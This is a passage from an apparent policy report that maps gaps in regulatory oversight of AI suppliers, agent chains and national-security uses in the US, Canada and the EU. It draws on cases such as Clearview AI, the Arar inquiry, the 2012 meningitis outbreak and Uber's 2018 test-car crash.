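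Kyle Hauptman, the NCUA's chairman during the 2025 audit, gave another reason for caution in a letter to GAO. He wrote that suppliers focus on banks, which hold ten times the deposits of credit unions, and that some might offer credit unions fewer or worse services if the NCUA added to their burdens. This risk is plausible for a small supplier deciding whether to enter the market, but smaller for one that is already examined because of its bank customers.

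Hauptman's position was a change for the agency. In 2015 its chairman, Debbie Matz, called its lack of authority over vendors a "regulatory blind spot" (CUInsight, *Matz comments on GAO’s NCUA vendor authority recommendation*, 2015). At a meeting of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings the federal financial regulators together, a later chairman, Todd Harper, thanked the Treasury secretary for supporting the same request (CUInsight, *Chairman Harper’s statement on vendor authority during today’s FSOC meeting*).

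In December 2024, FSOC asked Congress to give power over suppliers to the NCUA and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the large mortgage companies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Oversight Council Argues for More Control Over FinTech* (2024). A year later, FSOC (2025) made the request only for the housing agency. Around the same time, the NCUA told a federal council that it might no longer need the authority, according to Pape's *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline* (2026).

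### The position in late 2026

The outage in Pape's headline happened in September 2026, nine months after that statement. It followed a longer outage at TruStage, a supplier that says it serves 93% of credit unions. In August, *CU vendor TruStage faces 14 suits over monthslong outage* (Pape, 2026) reported that the company expected most key processes to be running by the middle of that month. One suit is a class action by a credit union. *Credit union sues TruStage over cybersecurity incident* (Pape, 2026) calls the case an early test of whether suppliers are liable for the security they promise.

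Neither failure is known to have involved AI. They show how much damage one supplier can do across an industry, but they don't show that examinations would have prevented it. Bank regulators can already examine many suppliers, but in September 2026 they and the NCUA still proposed closer oversight of *core providers*, the companies that run basic systems such as account records. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the regulators think these firms sometimes give banks little transparency.

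The regulators extended the comment deadline for their proposed guidance on outside suppliers to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America. Guidance can specify what a credit union should ask of its suppliers, but it cannot give the NCUA powers beyond those in its statute.

A bill in the House of Representatives would give both the NCUA and the housing agency power over suppliers, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*. The bill's sponsor, Bill Foster, argues that AI is making cyberattacks on suppliers more sophisticated. The Defense Credit Union Council, a trade group, replied that Congress should first identify the specific gap and explain why existing powers are insufficient. GAO has mostly identified the gap, but explaining why existing powers are insufficient is harder, because nobody has shown how often the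 NCUA failed to get evidence it needed from a supplier.

A previous version of the bill passed a House committee two Congresses ago but never reached a vote of the full House. The NCUA now has a new chair. Law360's *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair* reports that the agency had briefly had no chairman or board members. The new chair could reverse the agency's view again, but only Congress can restore the power.

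### Police use of Clearview AI

In the credit union case, the main regulator has no power over the supplier. In the Canadian dispute over Clearview AI, commissioners had power over both the police and the company, and the main disagreement was about how much the police had to check.

Clearview had copied more than three billion pictures from social media and other websites. An officer could upload a photograph of an unknown person and receive matching pictures with links to their sources. In February 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta reported that the company had broken their private-sector privacy laws by collecting images of people's faces without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. Clearview answered that the laws did not apply to it and that it needed no consent for pictures anyone could see. It had left the Canadian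 market in 2020, when the RCMP was its last client there.

The federal commissioner reported separately on the RCMP in June 2021. The force at first denied using Clearview, then said it had used the service mainly to find and rescue victims of online child abuse, but it could not account for most of its searches. The commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions, by collecting information from a company that had gathered it unlawfully.

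The RCMP disagreed. The act requires the information a federal institution collects to relate directly to its activities, and it does not expressly mention checking how a supplier got it. The force argued that such a duty would be unreasonable, but still agreed to carry out the commissioner's recommendations, including better checks on new technology. The commissioner asked Parliament to write the duty into the act, since he could not take this kind of finding to court. In a matrix, the commissioner would score 2 for the RCMP's use of the service, with the notes "cannot issue orders" and "duty to check suppliers disputed".

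The RCMP's argument has some merit, because few police officers could audit how a foreign company built a database. But the RCMP can ask a supplier where its data came from and refuse to buy if the answer is poor. Without a duty to do this, police could buy information that they could not lawfully gather themselves.

Provincial commissioners had more success with the company. In December 2021 the three provinces ordered Clearview to stop collecting residents' pictures and to delete those it had. Clearview challenged British Columbia's order and lost in 2024, then lost again on appeal in February 2026, when the court ruled that the province's privacy law could apply to it. British Columbia's commissioner can therefore make orders against a company that supplied the federal police, although he has no power over the police themselves.

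Collecting on such an order abroad is harder. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview about €90 million in total, and the company disputes that EU law applies to it.

Clearview came under these laws because it collected the pictures itself. If a supplier sold only face-matching software and the police ran it on their own photographs, the supplier might hold no personal information. A privacy commissioner could still examine the police, but would probably have no power to demand the supplier's test results on how often the software picks the wrong person.

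### Contract terms as a substitute for jurisdiction

An oversight body that cannot examine a supplier may be able to make the supplier's customer obtain access by contract. The NCUA does this for credit union service organisations, which are companies that credit unions invest in. Before a federal credit union invests in or lends to one, the company must agree in writing to let the NCUA see its books and records. This works because the credit union is providing the money. An ordinary customer has less leverage, and FSOC noted in 2025 that small firms have less power to negotiate contractual rights and fewer resources to monitor suppliers.

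The main US rules for how federal agencies buy AI are in memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025 but not national security systems. Agencies must set out who owns the data and the results, and must prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts should also let the agency monitor the system's performance, and contracts for high-impact uses must support the safeguards OMB requires, such as testing before use.

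The rules changed in December 2025, when OMB issued M-26-04 to carry out an executive order on "woke AI". Contracts for large language models must now require suppliers to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Suppliers must also provide documents about the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. But the order directed OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agency may therefore have a right to outputs that meet a certain standard but little access to evidence of why a model failed to meet it.

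In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing schedule, proposed a standard AI clause that would make a contractor responsible for the outside companies whose AI it uses. The clause would give the agency one company to hold to account, even if that company cannot control its own suppliers.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making deals more directly with access. It applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a permit. If the software is proprietary, the department must make sure that the government keeps the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do the same. The supplier must also deliver every released version to the department, so that an investigator can test the version used for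 the decision.

The directive probably would not have covered the RCMP's Clearview searches, because finding a suspect's name is an investigative step and not an administrative decision.

Only the parties can normally enforce a contract. An American agency can withhold payment, demand corrections or end the contract, and a Canadian department can do much the same. But an agency that depends on a system may not want to end the contract, and no outside body can force the agency to use its rights. GAO and the agency's inspector general can often examine a contractor's records on a federal contract, so they are partial exceptions to the problem described at the start of this section.

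The contract protects the people affected by the system less than it protects the agency. If a contractor's software wrongly marks a veteran's benefit claim as suspicious, she can appeal the agency's decision, but she usually cannot sue the contractor for breaking its promise to test the software. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let a county sue drug companies over prices they had agreed with the federal government, even though the county's clinics were among the intended beneficiaries.

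In Canada she would have somewhat more recourse, because the directive requires notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. She could also ask the Federal Court to review it. Those rights are against the department, so she would depend on officials to obtain the supplier's evidence.

A contract term changes an oversight body's score in a coverage matrix only if it gives that body power. If the term gives the body access to the supplier, as under the NCUA's rule, the cell can score 1, with a note that the access comes from a contract and may end with it.

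### Agents that chain several companies' systems

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task in several steps and can use other software, including other companies' agents. Each handover can add another supplier, and the organisation that started the task may not know every supplier involved.

A hypothetical clinic in Lyon uses an AI recruitment agent to fill a nursing post. The agent sends a Polish applicant's CV to another company's translation agent, which mistranslates her specialist qualification as a basic one. The recruitment agent then ranks her near the bottom. Its maker can say that the agent correctly ranked the text it received, and the translation company can say that it never offered its product for use in hiring.

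One argument is that such chains have no provider of their own under the EU's AI Act. The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. In the clinic's case, each agent has a provider, but the combination that misjudged the nurse may have none.

The argument fails if the recruitment company built the translation agent into its product. The company sells the whole product under its own name for hiring, a high-risk purpose, so it is the provider and is responsible for the product's parts. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs.

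It also fails in most cases where the clinic connected the agents itself. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A clinic that told a general-purpose agent to rank applicants could therefore become the provider. A small clinic might not realise this, and the duties would then go unenforced, but they would still apply.

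The argument is strongest when the recruitment agent finds the translation agent on its own during the task. Nobody designed or sold that pairing, and the two companies have no agreement about hiring. No provider is responsible for the combination as a separate system. But the recruitment company is still the provider of the recruitment agent. Its risk assessment must consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems, and its technical documents must describe how the agent interacts with those systems.

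The weakness this argument describes is therefore real but overstated. The applicant's case has a provider, and French authorities can examine the clinic and the recruitment company. The data protection authority can also examine the translation company, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives such authorities power over companies that process personal data for others. But the Act does not clearly require anyone to test the particular pair of agents that failed, and a new regulator would not fix that weak rule. The high-risk duties for hiring also do not start until December 2027.

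A chain that handles no personal data has less protection. If two companies' purchasing agents agreed on a bad price for hospital supplies, data protection law would not apply, and buying supplies is not on the high-risk list. General contract law might still determine who pays.

If the American credit union's loan agent used one company's model and another company's income-checking agent, the NCUA could examine neither supplier. A bank regulator could examine the service that the first supplier performs for a bank, but the extent of its power over that supplier's own suppliers is less clear. A list-maker should therefore give each known link in a chain its own row and add a row for the combined result, because a body that scores 2 for the first company may score 0 for the third.

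Even a body with power over every company needs to know where an error began. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the final action, with an entry for each handover between agents. In the Lyon case, this record would show that the nurse's qualification changed in translation. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, a rule that would cover the recruitment agent but not the translation agent.

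## Government and security uses exempted from the ordinary rules

Legislators deliberately exempt some government uses of AI from the ordinary rules. Intelligence services and armies depend on secrecy, and an entry in a public register could warn the people they are watching. An AI regulator therefore often scores 0 for these uses, and the list-maker has to find out whether another body oversees them. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is the main body that examines Canada's security services. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), without specialised review, secrecy would leave much of what security services do "immunized from scrutiny".

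### The European exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act leaves member countries' national security powers untouched. It also excludes AI systems from the Act when they are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This applies to any type of organisation, including a private company or a police force that uses AI only for national security. Systems that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU are also excluded if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes.

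According to its opening paragraphs, the Act applies to a rescue service that borrows an army's image-recognition software to look for flood victims. But an intelligence service may buy a system on the civilian market and use it without following the Act.

National security does not exempt everyone who helps a security service from the ordinary rules. In 2020, in cases brought by Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applies when a country requires phone companies to keep or hand over customers' data for security reasons.

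Each country decides who examines the excluded uses. The Dutch intelligence review committee, the CTIVD, has direct access to the intelligence services' files and systems, and its complaints department can order the services to stop an investigation or delete data. In France, an independent commission, the CNCTR, gives the prime minister an opinion before the services run algorithms over phone and internet connection data to detect threats. If the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, France's highest administrative court must rule.

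The AI Act's exclusion depends on the purpose of a use, but a reviewer's mandate often depends on which agency carries it out. Suppose a country's reviewer may examine only the intelligence service, and a customs office uses AI to look for foreign agents. The AI authority has no power because the purpose is national security, and the reviewer has none because customs is outside its mandate. Anyone looking for oversight gaps in an EU country should therefore check for security work done by agencies that the reviewer cannot examine. Military AI has even fewer outside examiners, usually only parliament and the public auditor.

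### The limits of Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies only to administrative decisions about people, and most intelligence work involves none. The directive doesn't cover translating an intercepted call, for example, though refusing someone a security clearance is an administrative decision. It also doesn't cover systems that a department is still testing.

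The original 2019 version also excluded national security systems outright. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issues the directive, has amended it several times, so the list-maker should read the scope clause in force on the date of the use.

Where the directive doesn't apply, people lose some rules but little outside oversight, because Treasury Board officials supervise it from within the government. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) also runs an algorithmic impact assessment, a risk questionnaire of the kind the directive requires, on AI tools it is considering, according to CFJC Today. It planned to begin testing tools in early 2026 for transcribing audio, translating and examining documents.

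Several outside bodies oversee the security services themselves. NSIRA can see all the information a department holds except cabinet confidences (the secret papers of ministers' collective discussions), and it makes findings and recommendations. The federal privacy commissioner can examine how the services handle personal information. Neither can order a service to change anything.

The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, can stop some activities before they start by rejecting certain authorisations for CSIS and for the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which gathers foreign intelligence online and defends government networks. In 2025 he issued 14 decisions, approving 13 in full and one in part, as rdnewsNOW (2026) reported. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) reviews how well the whole system works, but a minister can block its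 review of an ongoing operation if that review would harm national security.

### The American carve-out

The Office of Management and Budget's rules on federal agencies' AI do not cover AI that is a component of a *national security system*. A federal statute defines this as a system, run by an agency or its contractor, that meets at least one of these conditions:

- its function involves intelligence activities, codebreaking and similar work for national security, or the command of military forces;
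- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to carrying out a military or intelligence mission directly, which does not include routine administrative software such as payroll;
- it holds information that the government classifies in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

Software that schedules repairs to an army base's plumbing would normally stay under the ordinary rules, while software that schedules air strikes would not.

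In October 2024 the Biden administration gave national security systems their own AI rules in a memorandum issued under an earlier executive order (White House, 2024). The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (White House, 2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. It also listed "high-impact" uses that needed closer supervision and required risk assessments before deployment, according to the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*.

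President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but a president can replace such rules without Congress, and the memorandum gave nobody outside the executive branch the power to check compliance.

The House and Senate intelligence committees can demand information from intelligence agencies, hold closed hearings and control the agencies' budgets. Inspectors general, who are independent investigators inside departments, can obtain documents and question staff. The head of the Central Intelligence Agency and the defence secretary can each block some of these investigations on security grounds, but must explain why to Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can review counterterrorism programmes, but it lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

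The GAO, Congress's auditor, has less access to intelligence agencies. In 2010, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on what the GAO could see. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that a congressional official called the draft "shockingly bad". The final directive required agencies to cooperate with the GAO, but generally to withhold information about core activities such as collecting and analysing intelligence. Intelligence agencies are likely to use AI for these activities.

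### Maher Arar and the reviewers who could not follow the file

In September 2002 American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him and held him for almost a year. A public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor reported in 2006 that the RCMP had given the Americans inaccurate information about him, including a claim that he was an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaeda. O'Connor found it very likely that the Americans had relied on this information. He found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security.

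A second report that December examined who could have reviewed such a case. The RCMP's investigators had exchanged information with CSIS, customs officials and foreign agencies. But one committee could review only CSIS, and a separate commissioner could review only CSE. The RCMP's complaints commission lacked the power to get all the files it needed. None of the three could follow information from one agency to the next. The border agency and the immigration department had no specialised reviewer for their security work.

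The federal privacy commissioner could look at all of these agencies, but only at their handling of personal information. So some outside body had power over part of every step, but none could judge the whole operation.

O'Connor recommended keeping separate reviewers and giving them legal "gateways" through which they could share files and investigate together. Thirteen years later Parliament chose a single reviewer instead. The *National Security Act, 2017* established NSIRA and abolished the committee that had reviewed only CSIS, according to openparliament.ca's summary. NSIRA's founding act took effect on 12 July 2019.

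NSIRA may review anything CSIS or CSE does, and any activity of another federal department that relates to national security or intelligence. In a review finished in 2024, it traced intelligence about Chinese political interference through six organisations, including CSIS, the RCMP and the foreign ministry. A reviewer with power over only one of them could not have followed the intelligence beyond that agency.

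NSIRA's mandate covers only federal departments, so it does not extend to a city police force. NSIRA can demand only information that a department possesses or controls, which may exclude a supplier's test results. An AI system that picks targets for a Canadian warship less clearly "relates to national security or intelligence" than a spy agency's translation tool does, so NSIRA's score for the targeting system should carry the note "untested".

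### Wide powers and slow files

NSIRA's right to information is very broad on paper. But according to its 2024 annual report, inconsistent answers to its requests are "routine" and some institutions resist its access rights, although several had become quicker and more thorough. In late 2021, NSIRA complained that delays at CSE were adding about three months to a typical review. It wanted to search some of CSE's databases itself, CKPG Today reported in *‘Systemic difficulties’ hampered review of Canada’s cyberspy service*.

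Direct access matters even more for AI, because a reviewer who cannot test a system has to trust the agency's description of it. In a report released in October 2025, NSIRA found that CSIS had wrongly described a new, secret technology for collecting information as an extension of an existing one, and had used it before meeting all the regulatory requirements. meadowlakeNOW's *CSIS pledges ‘robust’ review of technologies in response to critical watchdog report* (2025) adds that CSIS promised to keep reviewing and improving its use of new technologies. An agency could make the same mistake with AI by treating a new model as a software update.

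According to Nardi's *Intel watchdog cancelled CSIS review because of lack of legal protection* (2025), NSIRA also cancelled a review of CSIS because its staff lacked adequate legal protection, although it had already found "issues of concern". In NSIRA's *Letters to the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security*, its chair asks Parliament for immunity for staff and an explicit right for the agency to enter government buildings, use databases and interview officials in private. NSIRA can already compel people to give evidence when it investigates a complaint, and it wants the same power in reviews. Parliament was supposed to examine the whole 2019 law in its fourth year, but the government missed the deadline, as Global News' *Liberals blow past deadline to review major national security law* (2026) reported in August.

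For *Who Watches the Watchers?* (2026), the professors Stephanie Carvin and Thomas Juneau interviewed 25 people from the security services and the review bodies. Many interviewees credited NSIRA's recommendations with real reforms, but they also described aggressive deadlines, shouting and bullying by its staff. Carvin and Juneau also found resistance to scrutiny, particularly in the defence and foreign ministries. They would keep NSIRA's powers and add a way to settle disputes over deadlines and documents.

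NSIRA's manner may well explain some of the friction, but it can't explain the outdated record systems that also slow its work or the statute that leaves its staff exposed to lawsuits. Fixing those problems requires money and amendments, and money is getting scarcer. NSIRA's *Departmental Plan* for 2026–27 projects about 12 fewer staff by 2028–29, from a planned 85. In a coverage matrix, NSIRA still scores 2 for security uses of AI, with the notes "recommendations only" and "slow access". A wider mandate would not fix either of those limits.

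### The study of AI in the security services

On 27 October 2025 NSIRA notified the government that it would review how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. The letter, reproduced in NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), went to the prime minister and 12 other ministers, with copies to 22 senior officials, including the heads of CSIS, CSE, the RCMP and the border agency. NSIRA can ask for documents, interviews and access to systems, and it warns in the letter that it may inspect some systems itself.

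meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that some recipients seem unlikely, such as the heads of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency and the Public Health Agency. Including them makes sense under a mandate that covers security work in any department. A reviewer limited by statute to the spy agencies could not have questioned these two.

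NSIRA describes the study as a baseline for later reviews that may reveal gaps or risks. It is therefore closer to a list of uses, the first step in any map, than to a judgment on one system. The list would be hard for anyone else to make, since CSIS and CSE have said that their work limits what they can disclose. They were responding to a federal advisory group that in 2024 urged the security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of their AI.

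In June 2026 NSIRA still listed the review as in progress, with no findings published. In 2024–25 its staff took an average of 16 months to complete their work on a review. At that pace they would finish this one around February 2027, while NSIRA's 12-month target would put completion in October 2026. Publication could take longer, because officials first remove sensitive information. Only five of the nine reviews NSIRA finished in 2024 were public by December 2025, according to its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025).

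New Zealand has shown that publication is possible by releasing an unclassified summary of a similar study, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security's *Review report of the agencies use of AI*. The summary leaves out technical capabilities and operations but covers how the two intelligence agencies approve AI systems and check compliance. It also notes that the country's intelligence law does not expressly address AI.

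### The border agency

Officers of the Canada Border Services Agency can question and search travellers, and detain or arrest people without a warrant. Yet for years travellers could take complaints about officers only to the agency itself or to bodies such as the courts, as PAXnews' *Liberals to create watchdog for reviewing border officer complaints* explained in 2022. O'Connor recommended independent review of the agency in 2006. NSIRA gained the power to review the agency's security work in 2019, but not to take public complaints about the agency.

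The government tried to fill this gap in May 2019 with the House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to amend the Royal Canadian Mounted Police Act* (2019), introduced shortly before an election ended that Parliament. A later bill, the Government of Canada's *Public Complaints and Review Commission Act* (2024), became law on 31 October 2024. It sets up a new commission that will replace the RCMP's complaints commission and also cover the border agency. The commission will investigate complaints, review specified activities of both organisations and recommend discipline. Former RCMP members and border officers who dealt with the public cannot sit on it.

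The commission's founding provisions were still not in force on 17 June 2026, almost 20 months after the act became law. In testimony on openparliament.ca, an official had told MPs that setting up the commission would take at least 18 months. Public Safety Canada's *Regulations for the Administration of the Public Complaints and Review Commission Act* shows that the department was still drafting the regulations and had not yet consulted unions and civil liberties groups. The commission scores 0 until the act's provisions take effect.

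The regulations may also set the boundary between the commission and NSIRA, which will take complaints about the border agency's security work. If software marks a traveller as high-risk and officers search her bags, she won't know whether she was flagged for smuggling or terrorism, so she can't tell which body to complain to. NSIRA has asked for regulations that let the two bodies share information easily. Without them, a complaint could stall between the two, much as the Arar file did.

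### A policing tool that moves into security work

The Atlantic Council paper calls the boundaries of security exemptions "porous" because the same technology has both civilian and defence uses. It warns that civilian rules will hamper defence, but a tool can also move between the two and out of its original overseers' remit.

In a hypothetical case, the RCMP buys software for a drug squad to sort seized video and match faces. Two years later, one of its national security teams runs footage of a pipeline protest through the same software, looking for a saboteur. The software wrongly matches a student. The RCMP passes her name to CSIS and the border agency, and officers question her for three hours when she flies home.

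| AI use | Privacy commissioner | RCMP complaints commission | NSIRA reviews | NSIRA complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCMP drug squad matches faces in seized video | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| RCMP security team matches faces in protest footage | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| CSIS stores and searches the match | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Border officers question the student because of it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 until the 2024 act is in force |

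The RCMP's complaints commission drops to 0 in the second row because it must send NSIRA any complaints closely related to national security. The privacy commissioner drops to 1 in the last row because he can examine the data behind the questioning but not the officers' conduct.

Every row has a 2, so no federal use here is a gap. NSIRA can trace the student's case from the airport back to the protest footage. Nobody could have traced Arar's case this way in 2002. But NSIRA has to learn of the case first, and the student knows only that border officers stopped her. She can complain to the border agency, which may not know the match was wrong. She could complain to NSIRA about the RCMP if she knew the RCMP was the source.

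People inside the organization can also easily miss the change of purpose. Any risk assessment done at purchase would describe drug cases, and the security team needs no new contract that might prompt someone to look again. The map needs a new row from the day the security team first uses the software, and access logs are the most likely evidence of that date.

If a city police officer on a joint team in Toronto ran the match, NSIRA could not review the city force. Ontario's privacy commissioner could, since she oversees municipal police, but she might not be able to see the classified federal files that explained why the team was looking at the protest. Canada's old problem of divided oversight would then recur between two levels of government.

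In the Netherlands, the data protection authority would normally oversee the drug squad's use under the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. The Act would not apply to the intelligence service's use if it were exclusively for national security, but CTIVD could examine it. In the United States, if the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) bought the software, the Justice Department's inspector general could examine both uses, because the inspector general's mandate covers the whole department regardless of purpose. But the public inventory of federal AI leaves out national security systems. If the FBI moved the protest search onto one, anyone using the inventory to list AI uses would find the drug squad's entry but no sign of the protest search.

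## How gaps in earlier technologies came to light

No reviewer could follow a Canadian security file from one agency to the next, and this came to light only through Maher Arar's imprisonment and a public inquiry. Similar gaps in the oversight of other technologies came to light through a disease outbreak, a crash investigation, a court ruling and a review that a government had planned in advance.

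| Case | Who people thought was responsible | What exposed the problem | How long officials had known | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug compounding, United States | State boards for pharmacies, the FDA for manufacturers | Meningitis outbreak, 2012 | About 10 years | A 2013 federal law with a voluntary category |
| Automated test cars, Arizona | A federal agency for vehicles, the state for drivers | Fatal crash, 2018 | At least 18 months | Crash reporting, but no federal approval before testing |
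| Fertility clinics, Canada | A federal agency | Supreme Court ruling, 2010 | 6 years | No new provincial licensing law in the next decade; Quebec already had one |
| Nanomaterials, United Kingdom | Existing regulators of chemicals, food and workplaces | Planned reviews, 2006 | 2 years | EU rules from 2008 on, with one threshold left in place |

### A pharmacy that two authorities could inspect

Compounding means mixing a drug for a particular patient, such as someone allergic to an ingredient in the factory-made version. State pharmacy boards oversee it, while the FDA oversees drug manufacturers. The New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts company, was hard to classify as either a pharmacy or a manufacturer. The state allowed it to make drugs only for individual prescriptions, but it sold large batches to clinics and hospitals and held licences to ship to at least 45 states.

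Between May and August 2012 the company made more than 17,000 doses of a steroid contaminated with fungus. Doctors injected it to relieve pain, and patients began to develop fungal meningitis, an infection of the lining around the brain and spinal cord. A year later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or CDC (2013), counted 751 infections and 64 deaths. CDC's final total was 753 cases, and the last patient it reported developed meningitis 26 months after the injection.

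The Senate HELP Committee staff report *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012) shows that warnings about the company went back more than a decade. The Massachusetts pharmacy board first acted in 1999, ten months after licensing the company, because the company was sending doctors blank prescription forms. The board closed the matter with a private letter.

In August 2002 the FDA learned that two patients had been hospitalized with meningitis-like symptoms after receiving the steroid that later caused the outbreak. It tested 16 unused vials and found bacteria in five. The following February, FDA staff met with the state board to decide whether the company was a manufacturer or a compounder. They settled on compounder, which left the case to the board. The FDA's inspectors recommended that the state stop production until the company could make its drugs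 reliably, and that the FDA go to court if the state would not act. Neither happened, and the FDA does not seem to have checked what the board did.

The board voted for a public reprimand in September 2004. The company's lawyer objected that publicity would lead to investigations in other states, and in January 2006 the board accepted a private agreement under which an outside firm inspected the pharmacy. The firm found that gloves had holes and that nobody had sanitised the floors for three months, but by April it judged the pharmacy largely compliant. Six days later a jury convicted two of the inspection firm's executives of fraud. *Testimony of Dr. Lauren Smith, Interim Commissioner* reports that the pharmacy's manager had meanwhile served on a state task force that studied the board's oversight of compounding.

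In 2006 the FDA threatened to seize the company's products without finding out what the board had done. It repeated the threat in 2008 and took no further action until the outbreak. In July 2012, while the company was still making the contaminated drug, Colorado's pharmacy board sent the Massachusetts board photographs showing that the company was shipping drugs without prescriptions. The complaint stayed in the Massachusetts director's email.

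Politicians disagreed about whether the FDA had lacked power or failed to use it. At a House subcommittee hearing in April 2013, the chairman, Tim Murphy, pointed out that the agency had conducted a wave of inspections since the outbreak, although the law had not changed (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, 2015). Margaret Hamburg, the FDA's commissioner, conceded that the agency "should have more aggressively applied existing authorities". But she also described the statute as ambiguous and said that some pharmacies were still refusing to let inspectors in. In two recent cases, inspectors had needed a warrant and an escort of US marshals.

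GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2013) contains evidence for both sides. Congress tried to define compounding in a section of a 1997 law, but one federal appeals court struck down the whole section and another kept most of it. The FDA therefore followed three approaches in different parts of the country. Between 2002 and 2012 it obtained 25 inspection warrants for all the products it regulates, 11 of them for compounders. Over roughly the same period it sent at least 31 warning letters to compounding pharmacies and took no enforcement action against any of them.

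In a coverage matrix, the Massachusetts board would have scored 2, because it licensed the company and could inspect it. The FDA's score would have been marked "disputed". The outbreak therefore came mainly from an unenforced rule. The unclear boundary between state and federal authority still mattered, because it gave the FDA a reason to leave the case to the state and, in 2011, to suspend routine inspections until it had rewritten its guidance.

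Oversight of other compounders had something closer to a gap. Some had voluntarily registered with the FDA as manufacturers and advertised themselves as "FDA-registered". Officials at the national association of pharmacy boards told GAO that states left some of these companies alone because they assumed the FDA was watching them. But the FDA did not routinely inspect them, because they made no FDA-approved drugs, and the states or the FDA could have discovered this by asking the other.

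States also lacked a list of which pharmacies compounded drugs. After the outbreak, Florida ordered every pharmacy serving the state to report whether it did. The state board had not known how many made sterile products, such as injections. The state found 946, about a third of them in other states.

Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013. The act removed the advertising restrictions that had caused the court cases and created a new category, the outsourcing facility, for companies that go beyond ordinary compounding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding*. These companies can sell sterile drugs without individual prescriptions. They do not need FDA approval for each drug, but they must follow federal good manufacturing practice rules, according to the FDA's *Information for Outsourcing Facilities*.

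Joining the category is voluntary, according to the section heading in the FDA's *Text of Compounding Quality Act*. A company that does not register must either compound for individual patients under state oversight or meet the full requirements for manufacturers. The FDA still has to find the companies that do neither.

The FDA expects to have 87 registered outsourcing facilities in fiscal year 2027, according to Lachman Consultants' *Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026). It publishes the date of each facility's last inspection in *Registered Outsourcing Facilities*, so outsiders can check how recently it inspected them. One researcher found that the FDA had inspected only 11 of 48 facilities that registered between January 2020 and April 2025. Inspectors had several objections to all 11, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Study finds "infrequent inspections" and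 widespread noncompliance in FDA 503B oversight* (2026). The researcher sits on that group's board, but the inspection dates are public.

The law clarified the FDA's authority, but GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2016) found another gap. Nearly all the states surveyed had rules on compounding by pharmacists, but not by doctors.

### A test car between two regulators

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The one employee on board was looking at her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The company had turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and Uber's own system relied on the employee to avoid a collision.

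The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents. It cannot make rules or impose fines, but Congress has told it to evaluate how well government agencies protect travellers, so it can examine a company, a state and a federal regulator in one inquiry. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB blamed the crash mainly on Uber's distracted safety driver and listed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

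The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. An automated test car fits this division badly, because the software and the employee share the driving. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems. It also didn't require cars to have emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard when it deactivated Volvo's.

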